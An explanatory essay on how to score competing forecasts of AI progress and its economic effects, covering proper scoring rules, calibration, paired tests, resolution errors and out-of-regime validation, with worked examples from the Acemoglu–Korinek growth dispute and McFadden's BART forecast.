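# Scoring competing forecasts of AI capability and deployment effects in conditions never yet observed

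## What does it mean to score a forecast, and why are new conditions a problem?

Scoring a forecast means grading it by comparing what a person or model predicted with what later happened. Weather services and election analysts do this routinely. Researchers now want to score predictions about how capable AI systems will become and how their use will affect output, jobs and safety. These predictions differ widely, and governments and firms have to decide which to rely on. Such decisions are usually based on past scores, but the predictions with the most at stake concern conditions that have never occurred, such as an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work that people do.

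A probability forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% probability that moderate AI progress would best describe the world in 2030, and a 14% probability that exceptionally rapid progress would. A single outcome can't show that a 14% forecast was wrong, because events with that probability should happen about one time in seven, so scores become meaningful only across many questions.

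Before a forecast can be scored, someone must decide what happened, under rules fixed in advance. This step is called resolution. For the 2030 question, a judge will have to decide which description of AI fits the world best, and two fair judges could differ. Questions about official statistics are easier to resolve, but the statistics are sometimes revised. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, updated figures cut US job growth by about 403,000 positions, so a question about employment has to state which release counts. A scoring rule then turns the forecast probability and the outcome into a number.

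That number means little until forecasters compare it with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a serious forecast should beat. The result can depend on which baseline they choose. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the survey above, the median respondent in each group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year, which is higher than the usual baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. But MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average US growth since 1947 at about 3%, which makes the same 2.5% look pessimistic. If growth came out at 2.9%, the 2.5% forecast would score better than the 2.0% baseline but worse than the historical average.

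Predicting is also different from fitting. A formula with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten past observations, whether or not they have a pattern, so a perfect fit shows only that the formula is flexible. An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with data that wasn't used to build the model, so flexibility doesn't help. In a backtest, analysts run this kind of test on the past by giving the model only what people knew before a chosen date and checking its predictions against what came after.

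Even a model that passes its tests may have been tested under only one set of conditions. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that such estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of dataset, which is accurate enough for the business. The method works because the link between a driver's age, car and city and the chance of a crash stays roughly the same from year to year. A regime is a set of conditions under which links of that kind hold. Suppose a city with mild winters has its first icy one. The insurer's estimates may have passed ten yearly tests, all on dry roads. From those tests, the insurer cannot tell whether ice will double everyone's risk, which would preserve the ranking of drivers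 but make every absolute figure wrong, or raise the risk most for inexperienced drivers, which would change the ranking as well.

### When the outcome is missing

People say that many AI forecasts can't be tested yet. This may be because the forecast date hasn't arrived, because all outcomes so far occurred under the old conditions, or because the outcome will never be observable. Waiting solves only the first of these problems.

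The 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress can't be scored until 2030 is over. Much of the field has the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The decision that a forecast was meant to inform may have to be made before the forecast resolves.

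There is plenty of data on how AI has affected the labour market so far, but it all comes from the old conditions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, traces the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In 2030, output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The muted effects in today's data therefore fit the early years of the extreme scenario as well as they fit the modest one. Someone who predicted small effects for 2024, 2025 and 2026 may have three good scores, but the rival accounts implied much the same for those years, so more data from them would not help tell the accounts apart.

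Counterfactuals are the most common kind of outcome that nobody will ever observe. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7% and sees the effect of AI in it. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimates 1.9% for the same year and calls the evidence of an AI effect thin. Better statistics may settle how fast productivity grew, but the effect of AI is the difference between that rate and the rate in a 2025 without AI, which no statistics can supply.

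A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, so it can't be scored if the condition is never met. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reproduces economists' forecasts that, if AI progress is extremely rapid by 2030, growth will be 3.5% a year by 2050 and 55% of adults will be in the labour force. If progress is slower, those forecasts can't be scored.

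Some outcomes would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, as expecting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Each year of steady growth fits this forecast about as well as it fits a forecast of permanent steady growth. If Yudkowsky gave a date, survival past it would count against him, but nobody could credit him if he were right.

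### Whose forecast, and of what

A score can rate a forecaster, meaning a person or a panel, or a model, meaning a fitted curve or an economic theory. The two kinds of score support different conclusions. A forecaster's track record, meaning their scores on questions that have already resolved, is evidence about their judgement, and it is attractive because they need not explain anything. AI as Normal Technology describes the forecaster as in effect asking for trust based on past accuracy, without showing the method. But people learn and change their minds, and nobody can backtest them properly because they cannot forget what happened.

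Because a model doesn't change after it is written, anyone can rerun it on older data, change one assumption, and trace an error to the part that caused it. But most models need inputs before they can predict anything, and an error may come from the inputs alone. For example, a sound economic theory can give a bad forecast if its user misjudges how fast firms will adopt a technology.

Capability forecasts concern what AI systems can do, usually in tests, while forecasts of deployment effects concern what the use of AI does in the world. The two can differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164, so opinion on deployment was also much less stable, shifting by 48 years compared with 13 for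 capability.

A good record of forecasting capability may therefore be of little use for judging forecasts of economic effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, only 5.2% of the variance came from disagreement about AI capabilities. Respondents who expected the same capabilities still expected different economic effects. A forecaster can also underrate the technology and still be about right on its effects. Inc. Russia reported in October 2026 that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic about AI's economic effects, concedes that models have advanced faster than he expected. He thinks his economic forecast is holding up so far because few applications are easy to adopt and also change how firms produce.

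### A forecast of under 1% and a scenario of 18%

The best-known contrast in this debate is between Acemoglu's forecast and a scenario published by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by less than 1% over ten years. In Korinek's scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares the two and puts the difference at 25-fold. Both figures are real, but the comparison needs some correction.

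Acemoglu's estimate has changed slightly. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he gave a ceiling of 0.71% over ten years and argued that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, puts the current figure at roughly 0.55%, with a GDP gain of 1% to 1.5%.

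*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain for the whole economy depends on the share of tasks affected and the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms will automate a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work. A total gain of 0.71% implies an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks, and a gain of 0.55% implies about 11%. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, Acemoglu calls his figure "no more than a guesstimate".

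It is still a forecast, because it names a quantity and a period, and he expects it to come true. But it will be awkward to score. He attaches no probabilities to other values, so nobody can grade it as a probability forecast. And because it predicts a gain due to AI, resolving it will require an estimate of the economy without AI, even after the ten years are over.

The 18% is a different kind of object. It comes from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task humans can. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth in their model is

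(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18.

Here A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year, ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how reluctant households are to postpone consumption. Korinek and Suh describe these values as standard in the literature, but there is no fully automated economy in which to measure them. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the answer would be 8%.

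So the 18% follows from a set of assumptions, which makes it a scenario. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) presents the simulated growth paths as illustrations of what is possible and warns against reading them as precise predictions. But he also gives each of his three scenarios (AGI in five years, AGI in twenty years, and business as usual) a probability above 10%, which is a loose probability forecast. His 2026 paper with Jones and others, whose extreme case reaches growth of 15% a year by 2030, gives no probabilities.

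The 25-fold difference comes from dividing a yearly rate by a ten-year total. Over ten years, 18% growth multiplies output by 5.2, and an ordinary 2% multiplies it by 1.2. The fast economy would therefore end up about 330% larger than the ordinary one. Acemoglu's account has a gain of at most 1.5%, so the gap is more than 200-fold. But the two figures need not cover the same years. The 18% is the rate the economy settles into after the transition, and in Korinek and Suh's baseline case full automation takes 20 years. Only their aggressive case, with full automation in five years, reaches growth of about that rate well within Acemoglu's decade.

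The two accounts cannot both describe the same decade, but the economists disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Korinek and Suh's own business-as-usual scenario yields about 2% growth. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that it is near. Much of the dispute is about whether AI that capable will arrive. Some of it is about what would follow, but the evidence on that is hard to interpret because the economists who forecast 3.5% growth under rapid progress were picturing systems that surpass humans at many tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume systems that surpass humans at all tasks.

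Governments have to plan before they know which forecast is right. AI Frontiers points out that a state that borrows against explosive growth risks a debt crisis if the growth never comes, while one that plans for modest change may face mass displacement of workers with an unemployment system built for ordinary times. The obvious way to choose between forecasts is to check which has been more accurate so far. Growth has stayed ordinary, which favours Acemoglu's forecast.

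Korinek and Suh's model shows why that may settle less than it seems to. Under business as usual, the model's growth rate is the yearly rate of task automation divided by one minus σ, where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. This gives 0.01 / (1 − 0.5), or 2%. Neither quantity appears in the formula that gives 18% growth after full automation. If the model is right, a forecaster could predict growth perfectly through decades of partial automation and still learn nothing from the growth rate alone about growth after full automation. If it is wrong and the familiar relationships persist, the same record would be an excellent guide. The scores would be identical in both cases, so the question for every track record and every tested model in this field is how well scores in one regime predict accuracy in another.

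## How do scoring rules rank two competing forecasts?

Whether a good score carries over to new conditions depends partly on what the score measured. Many scoring formulas that look sensible give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Suppose an organiser grades forecasts by the distance between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance and reports it can expect a distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% instead lowers the expected distance to 0.30, so the forecaster can expect a better score by exaggerating.

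A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005 technical report; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than what the forecaster believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists developed such rules into a systematic way of assessing forecasts during the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

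The Brier score, the squared gap between probability and outcome, is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The second term is the score that even a perfectly informed forecaster must expect, and it varies from question to question.

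Gneiting and Raftery show how badly an improper rule can mislead forecasters. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made by running a weather model five times from different starting conditions, and tested how wide a spread to put around the average of the five runs. The actual errors were 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs implied. Four proper rules gave their best scores when the spread was widened by factors between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper rules, which reward only the probability placed at or near the observed value, gave their best scores when the spread was shrunk to 5% and 2% of its size, so a forecaster who followed either would have claimed near certainty while making the same errors.

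### What each formula punishes

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two common rules are

Brier score = (p − x)²

Log score = log p if x = 1, and log(1 − p) if x = 0.

The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, because it has no lower limit, whereas a Brier score can never be worse than 1. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores, in natural logarithms, are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the event a probability of zero gets a log score of minus infinity, which no number of later successes can make up for.

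Forecasts of a quantity, such as economic growth, need a different formula. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of y or less. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where x is now the observed value and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 for every y at or above it and 0 below. For each threshold y, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the quantity be y or less?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds. In this form, lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the distance between that number and the outcome, which makes it possible to compare a bare figure with a full probability forecast.

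Suppose three forecasters expect growth of 2.5%. One gives only that number, the second gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the third gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If growth is 4.5%, their CRPS values are 2.00, 1.72 and 1.45, where lower is better. If growth is exactly 2.5%, they are 0, 0.12 and 0.23. The CRPS depends mainly on the distance between forecast and outcome, so an overconfident forecaster who misses by two points does only slightly worse than a cautious one. The gap is far larger under the log score, where higher is better. Applied to the height of each bell curve at 4.5%, it gives −8.2 for the narrow curve and −2.9 for the wide one. The log score also gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome, and Gneiting and Raftery report that statisticians disagree about whether a score should.

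### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing, though people often treat calibration as the main sign of a good forecaster because it is easy to explain and plot.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals, where forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 answers is yes. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of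 20% rather than the forecast 10%. Yet anyone who wanted to know the next pope would prefer the second forecast. It also scores better under both rules, improving the average Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0085 and the total log score from −5.6 to −3.2.

The Brier score can reward the second forecaster because calibration is only one of its parts. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) sets out Allan Murphy's classical decomposition of the score, which groups forecasts with similar probabilities. The average score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how much the groups differ in how often their events happen. If half of all events happen, the uncertainty is 0.25. A forecaster who always answers 50% has no calibration error but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and scores 0.25. One who correctly sorts them into 80%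 and 20% groups also has no calibration error, but the last term lowers the score by 0.09, to 0.16.

### Two rules, two winners

In the table below, two invented forecasters answer the same five questions. Ana is bold and Ben is cautious.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Ana's Brier | Ben's Brier | Ana's log | Ben's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.1600 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
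| 2 | Yes | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.1600 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 3 | No | 5% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.1600 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 4 | No | 5% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.1600 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| 5 | Yes | 1% | 35% | 0.9801 | 0.4225 | −4.61 | −1.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.9901 | 1.0625 | −4.81 | −3.09 |

Ana wins on the Brier score and Ben wins on the log score. Both rules are strictly proper, so neither forecaster could expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. The rules differ in how much weight they give one very confident error relative to four good answers.

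One way to choose between the rules is by how people will use the forecasts. Paying for protection against a loss makes sense if the probability of the loss is higher than the cost ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper rule for yes-or-no questions amounts to a weighted sum over all such decisions. The Brier score weights every cost ratio equally. The log score weights a ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a precaution that costs 1% of the loss counts about 25 times as much as one that costs half of it. If question 5 was about a disaster, Ana's 1% would have led people to skip cheap precautions that Ben's 35% would have led them to take. Someone who cares mostly about cheap protection against large losses has reason to prefer the log score, and so Ben.

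### Scores as evidence

The log score has another attraction, which is that differences in it measure evidence. Multiply together the probabilities that Ana gave to what actually happened: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0081. For Ben, the product is 0.0454. The ratio of the two, about 5.6 in Ben's favour, is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the outcomes favour one set of probabilities over another. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

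log (Bayes factor) = Ben's total log score − Ana's total log score = −3.09 − (−4.81) = 1.72,

and e raised to the power 1.72 is about 5.6. Someone who began with even odds on whose probabilities were right should now put 85% on Ben's. After four questions, the outcomes had favoured Ana by 6.3 to 1. The fifth favoured Ben by 35 to 1.

A Bayes factor compares only the forecasts it is given. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have beaten Ana by a factor of 3.8 and lost to Ben by a factor of only 1.5, so even Ben did only slightly better than chance.

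If two forecasters give the same probability to what happens, the Bayes factor is 1 and its logarithm is 0, even if the outcome surprises both of them. Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios predict similar outcomes up to 2027, so data from that period can do little to separate them.

### Comparing forecasters question by question

Five questions are far too few to establish which forecaster is better. To tell a real difference from luck, analysts usually use a paired comparison, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the analyst takes the difference between their scores on each one. This removes the variation that comes from the questions. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.02 on an easy question and 0.30 on a hard one, while the other scores 0.05 and 0.33. Each forecaster's scores vary widely, but the difference between the forecasters is 0.03 both times.

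Ana's Brier score is better than Ben's by 0.1575 on each of the first four questions, and Ben's is better by 0.5576 on the fifth. Ana's average lead over the five questions is 0.014, which is a tenth of its standard error of 0.14.

Even a substantial advantage takes many questions to detect. Suppose a market prices every event at 50%, while a forecaster knows that the true probability is 64%. By the proof above, the forecaster's expected advantage is 0.14², or about 0.02 per question. The difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.13, so it takes about 370 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who run a benchmark that scores AI systems against market prices, calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions.

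Forecasts of economic series raise a further problem, because successive errors are related. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, extends the paired comparison to this case. The analyst picks a scoring rule, computes both forecasters' scores for each period, and takes the difference d for each period and its average d̄ over all n periods. The next step is to estimate the long-run variance V, which is the ordinary variance of the differences plus twice the covariances between differences one period apart, two periods apart, and so on. The test statistic is

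DM = d̄ / √(V / n).

A value beyond about ±2 is unlikely if the two forecasts are equally accurate.

Suppose two forecasters each make 20 quarterly forecasts of growth over the coming year, and their scores differ by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating the quarters as independent gives 0.05 / (0.10 / √20) = 2.2, which looks significant. But forecasts made in March and June share nine of their twelve months. If the differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three quarters apart, V is four times the ordinary variance, so the 20 forecasts carry as much information as five independent ones and the statistic falls to 1.1.

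With so little data, the test can fail altogether. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that when forecasts look several periods ahead and the sample is small, the estimate of V is often negative, so the formula requires the square root of a negative number. Annual forecasts of AI's economic effects, with only a few years of outcomes, are exposed to this problem.

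Diebold later objected in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2015) that he and Mariano had intended the test for comparing forecasts, while much of the later economics literature used it to compare the models behind them. Part of the reason may be that forecasts from people are scarce. In a comment on his article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) thought the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts such as those in surveys.

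A correct model can produce bad forecasts. Suppose growth does depend on ten quantities, but an economist has only 20 years of data to estimate their effects. The estimates will be poor, and a "no change" forecast may well beat the model's predictions even though "no change" describes the economy wrongly. A test comparing the two forecasts would correctly find that the "no change" forecasts were better, but that wouldn't show that growth doesn't depend on the ten quantities. With 200 years of data, the model's forecasts might be better.

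Diebold recommends comparing models with simpler methods that use the full sample. These methods can penalize flexibility, so they need not favor a model just because it fits past data closely. One of them, the Bayesian information criterion, takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable number. A model can also be scored by having it predict each observation using only earlier ones and adding up the log scores. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by the statistician Philip Dawid that the ratio of the criterion to this total approaches 1 as data accumulate.

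### Scores from different questions

Ranking two forecasters by their raw scores assumes that both answered the same questions. If they didn't, the scores may mostly reflect which questions they faced. Someone who knows only the base rate b, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, expects a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who knows only the base rate scores about five times better on the rarer events. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that when forecasters choose their own questions, their apparent expertise depends partly on that choice.

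Scoring both forecasters on the same questions doesn't remove the problem if the questions have different base rates. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% events gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events averages about 0.10 and wins. An average Brier score therefore gives little weight to skill at predicting rare events, although those may be the events that matter most.

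Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a baseline by the largest improvement possible. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the baseline gets 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, however, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

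Another repair is to adjust for question difficulty. The usual model, a two-way fixed effects model, treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and noise, and estimates all the skills and difficulties together. It can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question, provided that others answered some of each one's questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, is similar and places skill and difficulty on one scale.

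ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced, originally compared forecasters on the same questions. AI systems had to answer all 1,000 questions in a round, and the organisers filled in any gaps with a neutral forecast. But its superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, answered only one set of questions, in mid-2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that newer AI systems face different questions, so comparing them with superforecasters depends on how the scores are adjusted for that difference. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

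According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench's tournament ranking measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market's squared error averages 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.20 on another. A forecaster who scores 0.06 on the first set is 0.01 worse than the market, and one who scores 0.17 on the second is 0.03 better, so comparing each with the market reverses their ranking by raw score. This is fair if the questions in the second set were harder, but if traders had priced them carelessly, the second forecaster gets too much credit for beating the market.

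The fixed effects model also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question. An adjustment estimated from questions about elections and share prices can't show whether a superforecaster would keep their lead on questions about an economy that AI has transformed.

Rescaling a score to make it easier to read can also stop it from being strictly proper. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which the research group Epoch AI describes as running from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the Forecasting Research Institute first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores, but withdrew the claim in March 2026. Preserving the order isn't enough to make a score strictly proper. The square root of the Brier score on a single question also preserves the order, but it equals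 the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration.

### Ten questions with one cause

A long list of resolved questions can contain very little evidence if the same event decided most of them. Suppose ten questions about AI companies will all have the same answer because each depends entirely on whether investment collapses next year. One forecaster gives 80% to "yes" on each and another gives 50%. All ten resolve "yes". Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent gives a Bayes factor of (0.8 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. But if both forecasters knew that the answers would match, they gave 80% and 50% to a single event, and the correct factor is 1.6 to 1.

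Questions are rarely linked that tightly. If every pair of score differences has correlation r, then n questions carry as much information about the average difference as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For ten questions, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 5.3, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 1.8, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 1.1. Adding questions helps less and less, because the total can never exceed 1/r.

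Shared causes also affect which forecaster scores highest. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether a long series of flips will favour heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time. Before the series starts, the honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which gets a log score of −0.69 per flip. Forecasters who guess the bias and give that side a two-thirds chance score −0.64 per flip if they are right and −0.87 if they are wrong. Their average is about −0.75, so the honest forecast has the better expected score. Yet in a long series, a forecaster who guessed right will almost certainly beat the honest one. The correlation between any two flips is only 1/9, but that is enough to make even a million flips provide less evidence than nine independent ones.

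The log score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The problem comes from the contest, because a prize for first place rewards the best chance of beating everyone else. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of one 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that no single event decides all the results.

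### When the resolution is wrong

A scoring rule grades a forecast against the recorded outcome, which can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially, and that an automated system in their earlier work made errors on 1% to 5% of questions. Errors are more likely when questions are vaguely worded.

Suppose a judge records the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the question. An event with true probability p then resolves "yes" with probability

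e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the judge errs 5% of the time, someone who believes that an event is 99% likely will get the best expected score under any strictly proper rule by reporting 94%. The rule still rewards an honest prediction, but of what the judge will record rather than of the event itself.

Paleka and colleagues consider forecasters graded on the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who pulls every extreme probability back to a fixed limit scores better than one who reports the true probabilities. For an error rate e, the best lower limit is 2e / (1 + 2e), so with a 5% error rate the best limits are 9% and 91%.

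The distortion is worst for unlikely events. If a judge who is wrong 1% of the time resolves 1,000 independent questions about events that each have a 0.1% chance, then on average about one event happens and the judge wrongly records about ten others. With 11 recorded events, a forecaster who correctly said 0.1% for every question has a total log score of −77, while one who said 1% has −61. That difference is equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 13 million to one in favour of the forecaster who overstated every risk tenfold.

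If organisers knew the error rate, they could apply the formula above to each report before scoring it, and forecasters would again get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In practice, the rate varies with the wording of the question and the method of resolution. Paleka and colleagues don't propose a corrected rule, because it would need a model of how the errors arise in each set of questions.

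## How can a model be tested on conditions unlike those it was built from?

Analysts usually fit a model to a random part of the data and score its predictions on the rest. This test, called a random holdout, can reveal that a model has merely fitted noise, but it doesn't detect models that will fail in new conditions, because both parts of the data come from the same conditions. For example, a car insurer that tests its estimates on randomly chosen drivers from dry winters can't tell from that test how accurate those estimates will be in an icy winter.

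Data ordered in time add a second difficulty. If analysts set aside random months, the model usually has data from the months on either side of each gap, so the test measures how well it fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts. For a quantity that drifts by an independent random step each month, the best estimate of a single missing month is typically off by 0.7 steps, while the best forecast a year ahead is typically off by 3.5 steps. Testing on random months would therefore make the year-ahead forecast look about five times as accurate as it is.

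A rolling-origin test scores a model only on data later than the data used to fit it. For example, the analyst fits the model to data up to the end of 2015 and forecasts the next three years, then moves the cut-off to the end of 2016, refits and forecasts again, repeating this through the record. The analyst can then average the errors separately for forecasts one, two and three years ahead. Because successive forecasts overlap, comparing two models this way requires the Diebold–Mariano correction for correlated errors. If conditions never changed during the record, the test can't show how well the model forecasts under new ones.

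Holding out only the latest period is simpler, and recent years are often the best guide to next year, but a poor model can pass this test if the data follow a strong trend. Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, discuss a model of young men's choice of occupation that economists fitted to ages 16 to 26 and then used to forecast ages 27 to 44. They call the test informative but doubt that it can distinguish between similar models, because the data trend strongly with age and the model has the trend built in. Backtests on AI capability have the same weakness, because most measures have risen steadily.

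The strictest design leaves all the data from one regime out of the fitting and tests the model on that regime. The insurer from the mild city could fit its model to cities with dry winters and test it on a city with icy ones. In *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2005) favor such a test because a forecast is less likely to match the outcome by chance when the two regimes are further apart.

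### When people respond to the change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect many economic models to fail this kind of test. Relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time. People adjust when the policy changes, so a relationship fitted under one policy may not hold under the next.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, and a government might have concluded that it could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But part of the link existed because workers and firms didn't expect the inflation. Once high inflation is the policy, people expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs fades. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and it applies to AI as well. Employers who now use AI to assist their staff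 may hire quite differently once it can replace those staff, so the past link between AI use and hiring may not hold.

One response is to model how people make choices. If people's tastes stay the same when a policy changes, as they may, a model built on tastes and constraints could predict the new behaviour. Economists have had only a few chances to test whether this works.

Among the earliest was the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, a railway under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which estimate the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. Such models had little to offer on a kind of transport that didn't exist yet. Daniel McFadden, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for this line of work, modelled individual travellers instead. In his method, each way of making a trip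 has a value V, which depends on features such as its cost, its travel time and the walk to the stop. The probability that a traveller picks option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Because V depends on an option's features rather than its name, the model can assign a value to a train that nobody has ridden.

McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, made its forecast before BART was running, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast had BART carrying about 15% of work trips, while his model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

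McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. Checking a single total can't detect errors that cancel out, and those errors might not cancel out in the next forecast.

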